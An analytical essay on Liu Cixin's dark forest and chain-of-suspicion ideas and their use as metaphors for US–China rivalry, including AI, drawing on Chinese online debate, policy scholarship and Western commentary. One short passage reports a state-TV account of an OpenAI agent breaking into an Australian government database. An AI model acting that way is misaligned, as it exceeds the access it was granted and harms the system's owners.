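# The dark forest and the chain of suspicion as metaphors for US–China AI rivalry

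## What are the dark forest and the chain of suspicion?

The dark forest is a metaphor for the universe from the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin's 2008 novel of the same name. Every civilisation hides, and destroys any other it finds, because it cannot know which ones are dangerous. The chain of suspicion (猜疑链) is the regress that stops them from finding out: A is unsure of B's intentions, of what B thinks A's intentions are, of what B thinks A thinks, and so on. Commentators in China and the West have used both ideas to describe mistrust between the United States and China, particularly over artificial intelligence (AI). They usually borrow only Liu's conclusion. He argued for it from premises that may or may not hold between two countries on one planet, and then wrote several hundred pages that complicate it.

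### The books

*The Dark Forest* is the second novel in a trilogy formally titled *Remembrance of Earth's Past*, which Chinese readers call *Three Body*. A magazine serialised the first novel, *The Three-Body Problem*, from May to December 2006, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Liu Cixin*. Both it and *The Dark Forest* came out as books in 2008, and the last novel, *Death's End*, followed in 2010. The English translations appeared in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Joel Martinsen translated *The Dark Forest*, and Ken Liu translated the other two.

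The plot begins during China's Cultural Revolution, when a young astrophysicist, Ye Wenjie, loses her faith in humanity after her father is killed in political violence. She sends a signal into space. A reply from the planet Trisolaris warns her that another message will bring an invasion, and she sends one anyway. The Trisolarans, whose planet moves unpredictably among three suns and may not survive, launch a fleet that will take about 450 years to arrive. They send sophons ahead of the fleet. These proton-sized computers spy on everything humans say or write and sabotage their physics experiments. In response, the United Nations appoints four "Wallfacers" to plan Earth's defence in their heads, where the sophons cannot see. One of them is Luo Ji, an unambitious sociologist and former astronomer who has no idea why he was chosen.

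### The argument, step by step

The reason goes back to a graveside conversation years earlier, when Ye Wenjie suggested that Luo Ji develop "cosmic sociology" from a few axioms, as Euclid had done with geometry. She offered him two. In Martinsen's translation (Liu 2015, *The Dark Forest, Prologue*), the first is that "survival is the primary need of civilization". The second is "Civilization continuously grows and expands, but the total matter in the universe remains constant." She said he would also need two other concepts, chains of suspicion and the technological explosion, but left without explaining either.

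Luo Ji takes most of the book to work out the rest, then explains it to his friend Shi Qiang, a policeman. In his account, a civilisation that discovers a neighbour can make contact, leave it alone, or destroy it.

When two civilisations make contact, the chain of suspicion keeps them from being sure of each other's intentions. Luo Ji calls a civilisation "benevolent" if it does not attack first. Even by this low standard, A cannot tell whether B is benevolent, or whether B believes that A is. B's belief matters just as much, since a peaceful B that fears A might strike in self-defence. Even if both are benevolent and believe the other to be, each may still not "know what you think about what I think about what you're thinking about me", a line from the novel quoted in *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice* (Whitman Cobb, 2021). Talking could in principle resolve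 the suspicion, but a message between stars takes years each way. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi’s Paradox XVI* explains that with that kind of delay, the two sides are unlikely to calm each other's fears before one of them acts on its own.

Luo Ji argues that even a primitive neighbour is a threat because of the technological explosion (技术爆炸), meaning sudden rapid progress that can make a weak civilisation dangerous before others have time to react. Humans hunted and gathered for something like a hundred thousand years, farmed for several thousand, and went from steam engines to nuclear weapons in about two centuries, which is very short on the timescale of the universe. A civilisation that looks harmless today may have overtaken its observer by the time the observer looks again. The Trisolarans sabotage human science for this reason, since their fleet carries the technology of the day it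 left, while humans have centuries to improve theirs before it arrives.

So the only option left is destruction. A civilisation that reasons this way must expect others to reason the same way about it, so it keeps quiet. In the speech that gave the book its title, which LitCharts' *Communication, Cooperation, and Fear Theme Analysis* reproduces, Luo Ji compares every civilisation to an armed hunter creeping between the trees. If the hunter comes across other life, whether "an angel or a demon", all he can do is shoot. Luo Ji offers this as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers find no trace of other intelligent life in a universe that ought to have plenty of it.

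### What each premise contributes

Under the survival axiom, nothing matters as much as staying alive, so no profit from trade or friendship can make up for even a small added risk of extinction. The axiom that civilisations grow while matter stays fixed gives them a reason to attack, because it makes even strangers who bear each other no ill will competitors in the long run. But these axioms do not make attack inevitable, because two civilisations could want very much to survive, see that matter is finite, and divide it up.

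The two added concepts close off this way out. The chain of suspicion prevents the two sides from reassuring each other, and the technological explosion leaves them no time to wait, so even the stronger side loses the usual comfort of its strength. Without the explosion, a powerful civilisation could watch a weak one for a few thousand years to see how it behaved.

*Dark Forest Theory*, a formal reconstruction by changkun, makes the same point by describing four situations in which both axioms are true and peace can still hold. The parties can verify each other's intentions, or someone can enforce a treaty between them, or defence is so much easier than attack that a surprise strike would fail, or they interact so often and so quickly that each can respond to a betrayal in the next round. Ruling these out requires more assumptions, and changkun counts five. Ye Wenjie named two of them. The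 other three (no authority above the players, long delays in communication, and an advantage for whoever shoots first) come with the novel's interstellar setting, so a reader can easily accept them without noticing. In game theory, it is less clear than Luo Ji suggests that all five together make striking first the sensible choice.

The theory in the graveside conversation also assumes that civilisations cannot see inside one another, which lets it treat them as interchangeable. Luo Ji objects that nobody can do surveys or experiments on alien societies, but Ye Wenjie has already told him why the subject should be simpler than human sociology: from far enough away, stars are points, and distance hides the particulars of the societies around them. Countries, however, can learn about one another from newspapers, defectors, trade statistics and the students they exchange. A defender of the analogy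 could reply that neorealism, an influential school in international relations, simplifies states in much the same way, as Chenchen Zhang (2024) observes in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*. Neorealism also starts from survival and permanent uncertainty about others' intentions, and sets aside how each state governs itself, so people who already think about world politics this way will find the dark forest familiar.

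### Two earthly relatives

Scholars of international relations had names for parts of this long before Liu wrote. In a *security dilemma*, steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe and provoke a response. Both can end up worse off even if neither wants a fight. Whitman Cobb gives a current example from space: Russia, China and the United States each describe their military activity there as protection for their own satellites, but the same equipment can be used to attack, so none of them can rely on what the others say.

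In a *Hobbesian trap*, two parties who would both prefer peace end up in conflict because each fears that the other will strike first. The name refers to the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who listed fear of others among the causes of war. The economist Thomas Schelling called this mechanism "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

QOSHE's *Why Western Strategists Should Continue Reading Liu Cixin’s The Dark Forest* (2026) equates chains of suspicion with security dilemmas, which seems a little too quick. A chain of suspicion is about what two parties can know of each other, and it could exist even if neither had ever built a weapon. A security dilemma requires one side to do something the other has to interpret, such as launching a satellite, and it can continue for decades as an arms race without anyone firing. Zhang better describes the dark forest as a more extreme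 version of the security dilemma, in which the stakes of being wrong are so high that a civilisation must not even let others learn where it is. The Hobbesian trap is closer to the moment of shooting in the forest, but it assumes that both sides want peace. The Trisolarans do not, because they need a new planet and Earth could be theirs. The trilogy's central war would have started even if each side had been able to read the other's mind perfectly.

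### Luo Ji's exception, and the Battle of Darkness

In the same conversation, Luo Ji tells Shi Qiang that the chain of suspicion is not a feature of life on Earth. He says communication ends the chain there after a link or two because humans belong to one species, have similar cultures, depend on a single ecosystem and live close together. In space, the chain can grow much longer, and something like the Battle of Darkness will happen before communication can end it.

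This passage is awkward for people who want to apply the dark forest theory to the US and China, because the character who discovers the theory gives reasons why it should not apply there. Two of his reasons, that people belong to the same species and live short distances apart, hold for Americans and Chinese as much as for anyone.

The battle he refers to makes things less comfortable, because everyone who fights in it is human. A single Trisolaran probe has just wiped out Earth's space fleet. Zhang Beihai, an officer who foresaw the defeat, has already fled in the warship *Natural Selection*, and the four ships sent to arrest him have joined him instead. The five crews name their society Starship Earth. Each ship carries about 2,000 people, Zhang notes in her account. Then the commanders realise that they lack the fuel and spare parts to get all five ships to another star, and that the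 others must have realised it too. No captain can prove to the rest that he is not about to fire. Zhang Beihai is still taking the safety locks off his hydrogen bombs when another ship's missiles reach him, a few seconds before he can fire. Only *Blue Space* survives. On the other side of the solar system, the crews of two other fleeing ships reason the same way, and *Bronze Age* survives. People on Earth send curses to both surviving ships. In a passage that Quotewise's *Liu Cixin* reproduces, neither crew answers, because to them the Earth is already dead.

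These crews shared a species and a culture, had served in the same fleet, and were near enough to talk with almost no delay. They had three of the four protections on Luo Ji's list, but these did no good. The ships had lost the fourth, the ecosystem, which meant enough supplies for everybody. With it they had lost any court or superior officer who could punish the first to shoot. The episode is evidence against an optimistic reading of Luo Ji's remark, that fellow humans need only keep talking. It is at least as strong evidence against the idea that people fall into the dark forest easily, since Liu had to take away his characters' planet first. The old rules still apply on Earth, where the authorities later lure one of the ships home, arrest everyone aboard and put them on trial.

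### Peace by threatened broadcast

Earth and Trisolaris coexist for decades, even though the dark forest theory is supposed to rule this out. Luo Ji makes it possible by using his theory to deter the Trisolarans. He first tests it by using the sun as an amplifier to broadcast the position of an unremarkable star, then hibernates for about two centuries. By the time he can check, somebody has destroyed the star. He now knows that exposure means death, and that the Trisolarans know it too. He scatters nuclear bombs through the solar system so that detonating them would broadcast the location of Trisolaris to the whole forest. Earth is a near neighbour, so it would very probably be destroyed as well. The Trisolarans halt their attack. LitCharts points out that the humans bargain for help with technology as well as asking the Trisolarans to go away, and takes this as a sign that painstaking communication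 can make cooperation possible even where it does not remove fear.

That reading is a bit generous, given that Luo Ji negotiates with his finger on a trigger, but there is some support for it in the book. In the final pages, Luo Ji and a Trisolaran wonder whether love might exist elsewhere in the universe and deserve encouragement, and Luo Ji speaks of a dream that "one day brilliant sunlight will illuminate the dark forest".

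The peace breaks in *Death's End*. One person at a time, the "Swordholder", controls the trigger, and when Luo Ji grows old the public picks Cheng Xin, a gentle aerospace engineer, to replace him. The Trisolarans, who have been studying the candidates, estimate the "degree of deterrence" at about 90 per cent for Luo Ji, 10 per cent for Cheng Xin and 100 per cent for the ruthless Thomas Wade. They attack as soon as Cheng Xin takes over and, as they predicted, she does not press the button. Earth falls under Trisolaran rule until a human ship beyond the Trisolarans' reach sends the broadcast. Other civilisations then destroy Trisolaris and, much later, the solar system.

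Whitman Cobb concludes that credibility does not pass automatically from one holder of an office to the next. The chain of suspicion assumes that no civilisation can know another's mind, but here one side reads the other's correctly and acts on it. That knowledge leads to war because the Trisolarans wanted Earth all along and only fear had held them back. Learning the truth about each other should calm two sides that would both rather be left in peace, but not if one is bluffing and the other wants what the first has.

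Liu also imagines ways a civilisation might show its intentions rather than just declare them. Late in the series, the humans learn of a "cosmic safety notice". They could surround the solar system with black holes that slow down light, sealing themselves in for good in a way any distant observer could see. Whitman Cobb compares this to what political scientists call costly signalling: the message is believable because a civilisation with aggressive plans would never seal itself in. The humans do not finish the project in time. But if such a notice is possible, the chain of suspicion can be broken even in deep space, though only at great sacrifice.

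No chain of suspicion could start among the Trisolarans, because their brains emit their thoughts as light, which makes thinking and speaking the same act. A human collaborator has to explain lying to them with the story of the wolf who dresses up as a grandmother. They cannot see how the wolf's plan could work, since they assume the children would have known at once what it wanted. Once they grasp that humans can hide their thoughts, they become afraid and break off contact.

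### What Liu has said about Earth

Liu has been fairly consistent in telling readers not to treat one another as the hunters do. He says so most plainly in his postscript to the American edition of *The Three-Body Problem* (also quoted on Quotewise), where he asks people to show the rest of humanity the kindness they feel towards the stars and to build trust between its different peoples. Beyond the solar system, though, he thinks it responsible to assume the worst. At the end of his essay *The Worst of All Possible Universes* (2014), he says he wrote about the worst possible universe in the hope that people would strive for the best possible Earth. Whitman Cobb, citing a 2019 *New Yorker* profile, reports that Liu has denied that the trilogy speaks directly to relations between China and the United States.

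In 2021 Liu Cixin talked to a Japanese interviewer about the quarrels between governments during the Covid-19 pandemic (Okuma, 2021, *Interview with Liu Cixin*). He predicted that disagreement would go on for a long time, but he expected it to become more reasonable and civil. He said the first need was more communication and understanding between cultures, and he thought modern information technology had improved the chances of this. His character Luo Ji says nearly the same thing to Shi Qiang.

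But Liu has also tied the forest to human history. In the 2014 essay, he responds to the Canadian novelist Robert Sawyer's optimism about meeting aliens by suggesting that humanity's position is closer to that of Canada's indigenous peoples before European colonists came. He told Okuma that he had modelled the shock of the alien invasion on the invasions of China by more advanced powers. Liu evidently thinks that people have met in something like forest conditions before, when they were strangers and one side had far better weapons.

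He also said in the same interview that a threat to the survival of the species would change values people now regard as sacred, and that they would have to accept the change. Zhang recounts a harsher version of this view from a public event in 2007. Liu asked the historian Jiang Xiaoyuan to imagine that the two of them and the woman chairing the discussion were the last humans alive, and asked whether he would eat her if that were the only way the men could survive. Jiang said no, and Liu called that irresponsible.

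In both cases Liu was talking about the extinction of humanity, not about one country losing ground to another. Still, a reader who believes a nation's survival is at stake can quote these remarks and skip the postscript. Zhang finds many Chinese social media users who treat the dark forest as a self-evident truth about the real world.

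## How do Chinese commentators use the metaphor?

Chinese writers described the world as a struggle long before Liu did. *How can you help us, Mr Darwin?* (Wojciuk, Górecki and Kowalski, 2024) traces this language to social Darwinism, the belief that nations compete as species do and that the weak ones go under. The belief spread through Chinese thinking about world order while foreign powers were humiliating the country, and it helped people mobilise against them. It also flattered believers by justifying their place above other groups at home and abroad. According to the paper, it still shapes Chinese nationalism. The familiar slogan "the backward get beaten" (落后就要挨打) summarises the belief, and anyone who grew up with it will find nothing odd in Ye Wenjie's first axiom.

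Liu's trilogy turned this old idea into a story. The New Yorker's *Liu Cixin's War of the Worlds*, the 2019 profile in which Liu disowned political readings, describes Chinese technology entrepreneurs who discussed the books as a picture of cut-throat competition between companies. Politicians also took an interest, and in 2015 Li Yuanchao, then China's vice-president, invited Liu to Zhongnanhai, the closed leadership compound in Beijing.

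### Zhang's study of online argument

Zhang's essay, which went online in December 2023, is the fullest account of the trilogy's place in Chinese political argument. The posts she discusses in detail date from 2020 to 2022, and none of them concerns AI. She chose columns and discussion threads that show a pattern, and did not try to measure how common it is. Her evidence shows how people use the books and how popular a few particular posts were, but not what share of Liu's millions of readers agree.

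Many of the writers she describes belong to the "industrial party" (工业党), a loose online current of techno-nationalists with no formal membership or leaders. They believe that technology decides the fate of societies, that advanced countries permanently threaten the survival of less advanced ones, and that sentiment and moralizing get in the way. Zhang calls their outlook "realist authoritarianism". They oppose feminism and other movements for social change mainly because they think these would endanger a country already under threat, and they care less about religion or tradition than right-wing nationalists elsewhere often do.

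The likeness Zhang finds between cosmic sociology and neorealism helps explain the metaphor's appeal. Both treat their subjects as "all identical", in Luo Ji's words, and trace suspicion to the structure of the system, so a new government or a change in one side's intentions would not remove it. Even Luo Ji's remedy has a precedent in neorealism, since Kenneth Waltz, the American scholar most closely associated with the school, thought that mutually assured destruction helped keep international order stable.

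But the online writers depart from both theories. If civilisations are all identical, it shouldn't matter whether a society is tough or gentle, yet this is what interests these writers most. Their favourite target is Cheng Xin, the Swordholder who did not press the button. They call her a *baizuo* ("white left", a sneer at progressive liberals) and a *shengmu* ("holy mother", someone too compassionate for everyone else's good). A columnist on the web portal Sohu read her as a satire of feminists and equal-rights campaigners, and claimed that the softening of society that kills humanity in the novels has already begun. Another writer, with about 100,000 followers on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, argued in an essay called "This is Not Trisolaris, This is Europe" that long peace and prosperity have ruined Norway. The writer compared Norwegian politicians to Cheng Xin, and the far-right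 mass murderer Anders Breivik to the ruthless Thomas Wade.

These writers draw far more on *Death's End*, where the outcome depends on one person's character, than on the impersonal theory in *The Dark Forest*. Zhang thinks the novels invite this reading. She argues that Liu's plot repeatedly links morality and democracy with destruction, and reason and autocracy with survival, though she does not accuse him of endorsing totalitarianism. Humans keep ruining their own chances because of moral scruples, and then an unscrupulous rogue saves what is left. Liu himself has criticised Cheng Xin. In remarks that Zhang quotes, he says she cares only for the peace of her own conscience, and that giving up one's conscience is much harder than giving up one's life. Zhang expects that Liu would dislike how the far right uses his books, but she concludes that its readings are not simply mistakes.

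### Earth as China, Trisolaris as the United States

The most direct application to world politics in Zhang's material is a 2020 Zhihu thread on why humans chose Cheng Xin as Swordholder. In all the top-voted answers, Earth stands for China and Trisolaris for the United States. One of them came from the official account of the Communist Youth League, the Party's youth organisation, and received more than 80,000 votes.

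In this comparison, Luo Ji's threat to expose both planets corresponds to Mao Zedong's view that a weaker country need not submit if its nuclear weapons can do terrible damage in return. The long peace that follows corresponds to the present. During that peace the Trisolarans win humans over with their culture, which the Zhihu writers liken to "peaceful evolution", the Chinese Communist Party's term for a supposed Western plan to end its rule through influence rather than war. For these writers, Cheng Xin's selection shows that the plan has worked. In an answer with more than 15,000 votes, one influencer wrote sarcastically that humans had come to see the Trisolarans as the "beacon of civilisation", which is how some Chinese liberals used to speak of America. They had also decided, the influencer wrote, that the Trisolarans' wish to destroy them was a lie invented by dictators. Chinese readers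 would recognise an echo of Mao, who said that the imperialists' will to destroy China would never die.

In Zhang's summary, the moral is that a nation should never take peace for granted, always put military strength first, and watch for an enemy with better technology and a seductive culture. This is an argument for deterrence. Nobody in her account of the thread recommends that China hide, as a hunter in the forest would, or attack before the Americans do.

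This use of the trilogy also involves no chain of suspicion. The chain starts from not knowing what the other side wants, and these writers are sure that they do know. They worry that their compatriots may have forgotten. If two countries are afraid because neither can read the other's intentions, an inspection or a frank conversation might help. But talking is a waste of time if one country has already decided to destroy the other, and any friendliness is a reason to be more careful. These writers are describing the Trisolaran invasion, in which the enemy is known, and have little use for the dark forest.

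The 80,000 votes don't show that voters want the parallel to guide foreign policy, since they may just have enjoyed a clever comparison. The question was about a novel, on a site that Zhang says is popular with techno-nationalists, and she admits that the answers can be entertaining. Still, the Youth League is a Party body, and it evidently thought the parallel useful.

### The same books read against the grain

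Callahan's *China's Global Strategy as Science Fiction* (2023) gives the novels much more weight. He argues that Xi Jinping's restrictions on civil society and independent thought have made the usual sources, such as official documents, interviews and opinion surveys, a poor guide to China's intentions. He recommends reading fiction instead, particularly Liu's. Zhang warns against this kind of inference. She points out that neorealism began in the United States, that Western politics also has admirers of stern masculine virtue, and that Chinese critics have themselves attacked the trilogy for social Darwinism and misogyny. So its politics are no more a "Chinese view of the world" than Waltz's are an American one. The dates are also a problem for Callahan, because Liu finished the trilogy in 2010, two years before Xi came to power. Anything it reveals about Xi's strategy is therefore accidental.

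Aleš Karmazin, of Metropolitan University Prague, draws almost the opposite lesson from the novels to the one the industrial party draws. In a 2023 article in the *Cambridge Review of International Affairs*, he reads them as a critique of China's long obsession with modernisation through development. He considers the trilogy an internal critique, which follows a tradition's own logic until the tradition starts to break down, rather than an external one, which attacks it from outside. In his view, the trilogy accepts the ambition to develop and then shows that development is unachievable, unnecessary and uncontrollable. The defeat of Earth's space fleet after two centuries of preparation fits this reading well.

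A techno-nationalist could answer that the fleet lost because it was not advanced enough. Anyone could say that after any defeat, which is roughly Karmazin's point about development having no finishing line. But his article examines what the text supports and offers no evidence that many Chinese readers read it this way. The legal scholar Chen Qi, whose 2016 paper Zhang discusses, does not. He describes the people of Cheng Xin's era as "last men", Francis Fukuyama's term for citizens grown too comfortable to strive. In Chen's account, they believe they have found universal values and go extinct because of them.

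### Chinese writing on AI borrows from the Cold War

Chinese texts that apply the metaphor to AI are much harder to find. Six searches in Chinese for Liu's terms in writing about AI found no text that describes the AI rivalry as a dark forest or a chain of suspicion. Six searches are not many, and search engines index little of what people post inside WeChat, so somebody has very probably made the comparison. But the trilogy's fame in China is weak evidence that it shapes how Chinese people think about AI. The searches did find arguments over the questions the metaphor is supposed to settle, such as whether to believe the Americans and whether to slow down. The writers mostly illustrated these arguments with Cold War stories.

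The most suspicious of them is a markets blogger who writes as Tang Erseng (唐二僧). On 16 September 2026 the business site Huxiu republished his WeChat essay *AGI的胆小者游戏* (2026) ("AGI's Game of Chicken"). Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned that AI might destroy humanity, perhaps within the decade, and had asked the US government for more regulation and a slower pace. Tang guesses that they want an AI version of the 1987 treaty in which Washington and Moscow gave up their intermediate-range missiles, so that they can slow down gracefully and blame disappointing revenue on circumstances beyond their control. He points out that investors had begun to doubt that the big technology firms could keep paying for so much hardware, and that both laboratories had postponed their stock market listings. The price of a unit of AI output had fallen by more than half from its peak, and apart from coding he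 could see no industry large enough to cover the costs.

Tang expects the plan to fail because, he argues, President Trump will not give up American leadership in AI, one of his showpieces, and the Chinese have learned from history that the backward get beaten. He advises Chinese developers to weld the accelerator down and to distrust Westerners who urge restraint in the name of universal values. Huxiu's summary of the piece does borrow a phrase from the trilogy. It calls the slogan about backwardness a "mental seal" (思想钢印), after a machine in *The Dark Forest* that stamps a belief into a person's brain so firmly that no evidence can remove it. This is odd praise for a reason to race, since it implies that people would believe the slogan whatever the evidence.

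Tang's argument partly resembles the chain of suspicion, because he treats a rival's call for restraint, which ought to be reassuring, as a trick. But readers can check the grounds for his suspicion. If Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares and reported excellent revenue while still asking for a slowdown, his explanation would be hard to sustain. A hunter in Liu's forest has no such evidence. The game of chicken also differs from the dark forest. Two drivers accelerate towards each other on a single-lane road, each hoping the other will turn aside. A driver wins by making it obvious that he will not turn, whereas Liu's civilisations survive by staying hidden. By Tang's own account, Trump does not intend to brake either, and if neither driver gives way, they crash.

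Two months earlier, Huxiu had published a very different essay, also from WeChat, by a writer using the name Zhe Kongkong (哲空空). *AI暗潮* (2026) ("AI's Dark Undercurrent") begins with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A Soviet submarine has lost contact with Moscow. American destroyers are dropping depth charges to force it to the surface, the air is running out, and the captain believes that war has begun. He and the political officer sign an order to fire a nuclear torpedo, but the order also needs Vasili Arkhipov's signature, and he refuses. In Zhe's dramatised version, Arkhipov reasons that if the Americans had wanted to sink them, they would have done it days ago, so the explosions must be a signal to surface.

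The scene resembles the Battle of Darkness in that a frightened crew cannot verify anything and has a weapon ready to fire. It ends differently because one officer works out his opponent's intentions from what the opponent has refrained from doing. Zhe uses the scene to argue that nuclear weapons are the only dangerous technology humans have ever managed to contain. The Ottoman rulers banned the printing press for nearly three hundred years and only weakened their empire. Zhe puts AI in the same category as nuclear weapons and thinks the great powers have to control it together. He notes that China and the United States already treat its misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups as a shared security problem.

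Zhe is hardly more trusting than Tang. He observes that Elon Musk signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI training and then started his own AI company, and that nobody could tell whether Musk wanted to save the world or to let his own product catch up. Both writers doubt the motives of the Americans who ask for caution, but one concludes that China should speed up and the other that the great powers should cooperate.

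State television has also used a Cold War comparison. In September 2026, Xi Jinping and Trump met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("A US–China AI 'Turning Point'?"), a report on the state broadcaster CCTV's programme World Weekly, compared the channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline. The hotline was an encrypted telegraph link that the two governments set up in 1963 because slow communication had nearly led them into nuclear war the year before. Robert Kennedy's son recalled on the programme that the last lesson his father drew from that crisis was to put oneself in the other country's position. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton added that the superpowers had cooperated to avoid nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over.

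The programme clearly endorsed dialogue, but it was not even-handed. The dangers CCTV described came from American systems: a chatbot that helped US military analysts mistake a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material, and an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government database. A viewer could come away supporting the hotline and convinced that the Americans are the ones who need it.

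### The language of officials and policy scholars

The Youth League's answer on Zhihu shows that the Party does not entirely keep the trilogy out of political talk, but the League was addressing fans on a fan thread. State media and university researchers describe rivalry and mistrust in more conventional terms when they discuss AI.

A common term is *boyi* (博弈), which means a contest or a game of strategy and is also used in the Chinese name for game theory. It leaves open how hostile the players are. Ni Hao uses it in *遏制中企?美国AI三巨头罕见合作* ("Containing Chinese Firms? A Rare Collaboration by Three US AI Giants"), published in the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper. He reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to stop Chinese competitors from training models on the outputs of the US companies' models, and he presents this as part of an increasingly fierce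 technological *boyi*. The other key word, "containment", is in his headline. It attributes a motive to the Americans but lacks the regress of suspicion that makes Liu's version interesting.

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, also thinks she can tell what Washington wants. In an August 2026 interview with the news site Guancha, *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* ("What Difficulties Does China Face in Competing with the US on AI?"), she said that three successive administrations had regarded China as America's most important strategic competitor in AI, based on what each had done. The first Trump administration restricted particular companies and deals. The Biden administration targeted the whole process of producing advanced AI, from chip design and memory to model training. The second Trump administration has made AI part of its technology diplomacy around the world. Cai predicted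 that further pressure on Chinese models would backfire by shifting the contest from catching up with America's closed models to competing over open ones that anyone can download. Her academic work uses a Western metaphor, the "Thucydides trap" between rising and ruling powers. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?"), she thinks AI partly loosens that trap.

Chinese scholars discuss the fear of a first strike as a question of "strategic stability". Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The Impact of America's AI Weapons on US–China Strategic Stability"), argue that in a crisis, AI in American weapons could tempt one side to use nuclear weapons first and make escalation more likely. In the longer run, they argue, it could start an arms race in which each side knows less about what the other has. An American analyst could make the same argument about Chinese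 weapons. This reasoning is close to that of the dark forest, but Ding and Jiang do not treat the outcome as fixed. They want China to improve its own AI weapons so that it can defend itself, to promote international rules for such weapons, and to look for common ground with the United States. Improving its weapons could make the other two aims harder to achieve, which is the usual difficulty of a security dilemma.

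Other scholars divide the relationship into parts instead of applying one picture to all of it. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025), in *特朗普2.0时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("A New Stage of the US–China AI Contest under Trump 2.0"), recommend a different approach for each area: managed competition in basic research, joint work on risks, complementary roles in civilian uses, and crisis management in security. Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), sorts AI relations between countries by how serious the risks are and how easy they are to identify. He calls the four resulting types regulation, joint development, confrontational racing and cautious separation, and countries may be in several at once. He also observes that when two governments disagree about how large a risk is, one will want to cooperate more than the other, which makes friction more likely. The chain of suspicion leaves out this source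 of friction, because each side might know that the other means no harm and still think it reckless.

Commentators who regularly meet their American counterparts use the most cooperative language. In June 2026, Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and colleagues (2026) published *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States"), a set of essays from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Xiao presents AI safety as a topic for cooperation that the two countries should not overlook, and Sun asks how they can make the "cake" of cooperation bigger. The centre has held fourteen rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019, and each side has published three reports on AI terminology. People who run such talks have an obvious interest in believing that they work. But comparing definitions makes sense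 only if some of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding, which the Zhihu writers would deny.

Chinese scholars have also objected to arguing about AI by analogy with nuclear weapons. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), identify two errors. One is to assume that AI resembles nuclear technology because both are disruptive, when they differ in their properties and in how they cause harm. The other is to see China and the United States as a new version of the two Cold War superpowers, which oversimplifies the world and ignores everyone else. Su and Jia still want global cooperation on AI safety, and think a framework suited to AI would serve it better than one taken from arms control. Their second objection also applies to the online version of Liu's story, which has parts only for China and the United States.

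## How do Western commentators use the metaphor?

Western writers who apply Liu's dark forest to politics mostly read it either as evidence of how Chinese leaders think or as a description of a trap that both the US and China are in. Their reading affects what they recommend, because two trapped countries both have a reason to look for a way out, while a country facing a rival with a hostile worldview mainly has a reason to arm.

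### The novel as a guide to China

In *America and China Are Entering the Dark Forest*, written for Bloomberg, the historian Niall Ferguson (2020) said that Liu's novel had taught him more about China's view of the world than any political text. He argued that China had started a second Cold War and that Americans should welcome it, partly because it had shaken the United States out of complacency about AI and quantum computing. At a conference the week before, Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google, had suggested that the two countries could compete and cooperate at once, as Samsung and Apple do. Ferguson replied that the Chinese Communist Party, unlike Samsung, may have no interest in such an arrangement.

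Ferguson's evidence that the novel reveals "how Xi's China thinks" is that Chinese technology companies revere Liu and that Wang Huning, whom he calls Xi's most influential adviser, has endorsed him. This shows little more than that the Party is glad to have a world-famous novelist. The rest of the column fits the metaphor badly, because hunters in Liu's forest stay hidden. Ferguson traces the breakdown in relations to Xi's decision that China no longer needed to hide its ambitions, as Deng Xiaoping had advised, and he quotes Chinese diplomats insulting other governments on Twitter.

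Ferguson's column also lacks a chain of suspicion, because he has no doubt about what Beijing wants. "They know full well this is a Cold War, because they started it," he writes. The Zhihu writers who cast America as Trisolaris are similarly sure of America's intentions, and, like Ferguson, they use Liu to tell their compatriots to stop hoping for anything better.

Luke Herrington focuses more on deterrence in his QOSHE essay, which equates chains of suspicion with security dilemmas. Western military reading lists often include only *The Three-Body Problem* from the trilogy, but he thinks strategists who read just one of the three books should read *The Dark Forest*. In his view, the novel turns deterrence from a theory about states into a law that governs every society, and there would be "staggering implications" for geopolitics if China saw the world this way. He also expects the novel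 to offer clues to future Chinese ideas about military power in space, and thinks it may shape the outlook of China's future leaders.

Herrington's four-part version of cosmic sociology splits Liu's axiom about growth and finite matter in two and leaves out the axiom that survival comes first. Civilisations still have something to fight over, but they lack Liu's reason for refusing every bargain. Herrington also says that weak civilisations must hide, but then says that deterrence is the only workable strategy for a minor state facing a great power. These strategies require opposite behaviour, because a threat works only if the other side knows about it. In the novel, Earth turns to deterrence after it has failed to hide.

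Whitman Cobb argues that Liu is worth reading because fiction can get military planners out of their usual habits of thought. She compares the trilogy with *Ghost Fleet*, a 2015 novel in which a Chinese attack on the United States begins at the International Space Station. More ambitiously, she argues that the trilogy's strategies, such as the Wallfacers and the Swordholder, show how Chinese strategic thinking differs systematically from Western thinking. Zhang's objection to Callahan applies here too, because one novelist is a small sample of a country's strategists.

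*The Three-Body Problem and International Relations* (Hutto and Whitman Cobb, 2026), which she has since edited with a colleague, mostly avoids this difficulty, because a scene from the novels can illustrate deterrence whether or not anyone in Beijing has read it. Its contributors use such scenes to explain deterrence, negotiation and game theory, as well as colonialism and feminist theory. The University Press of Florida, which published the book in June 2026 as an introduction to international relations, calls the trilogy a "teaching tool".

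### Distrust without a remedy

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is closer to Liu's own reasoning because it focuses on what each government can know about the other. China believes that the United States wants to contain it and perhaps to bring down its government. It can't rely on American denials, since the United States has helped to topple governments before, including friendly ones, and many Americans would support regime change in China if the chance came. China promises never to seek hegemony, but the United States cannot tell whether Chinese leaders mean it, because outsiders have no access to their discussions. Each side also knows that the other has good grounds for distrust, which extends the chain of suspicion.

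The article concludes that neither side can change this without becoming a different kind of country. China would have to undertake sweeping political reforms or let the United States wiretap its leaders.

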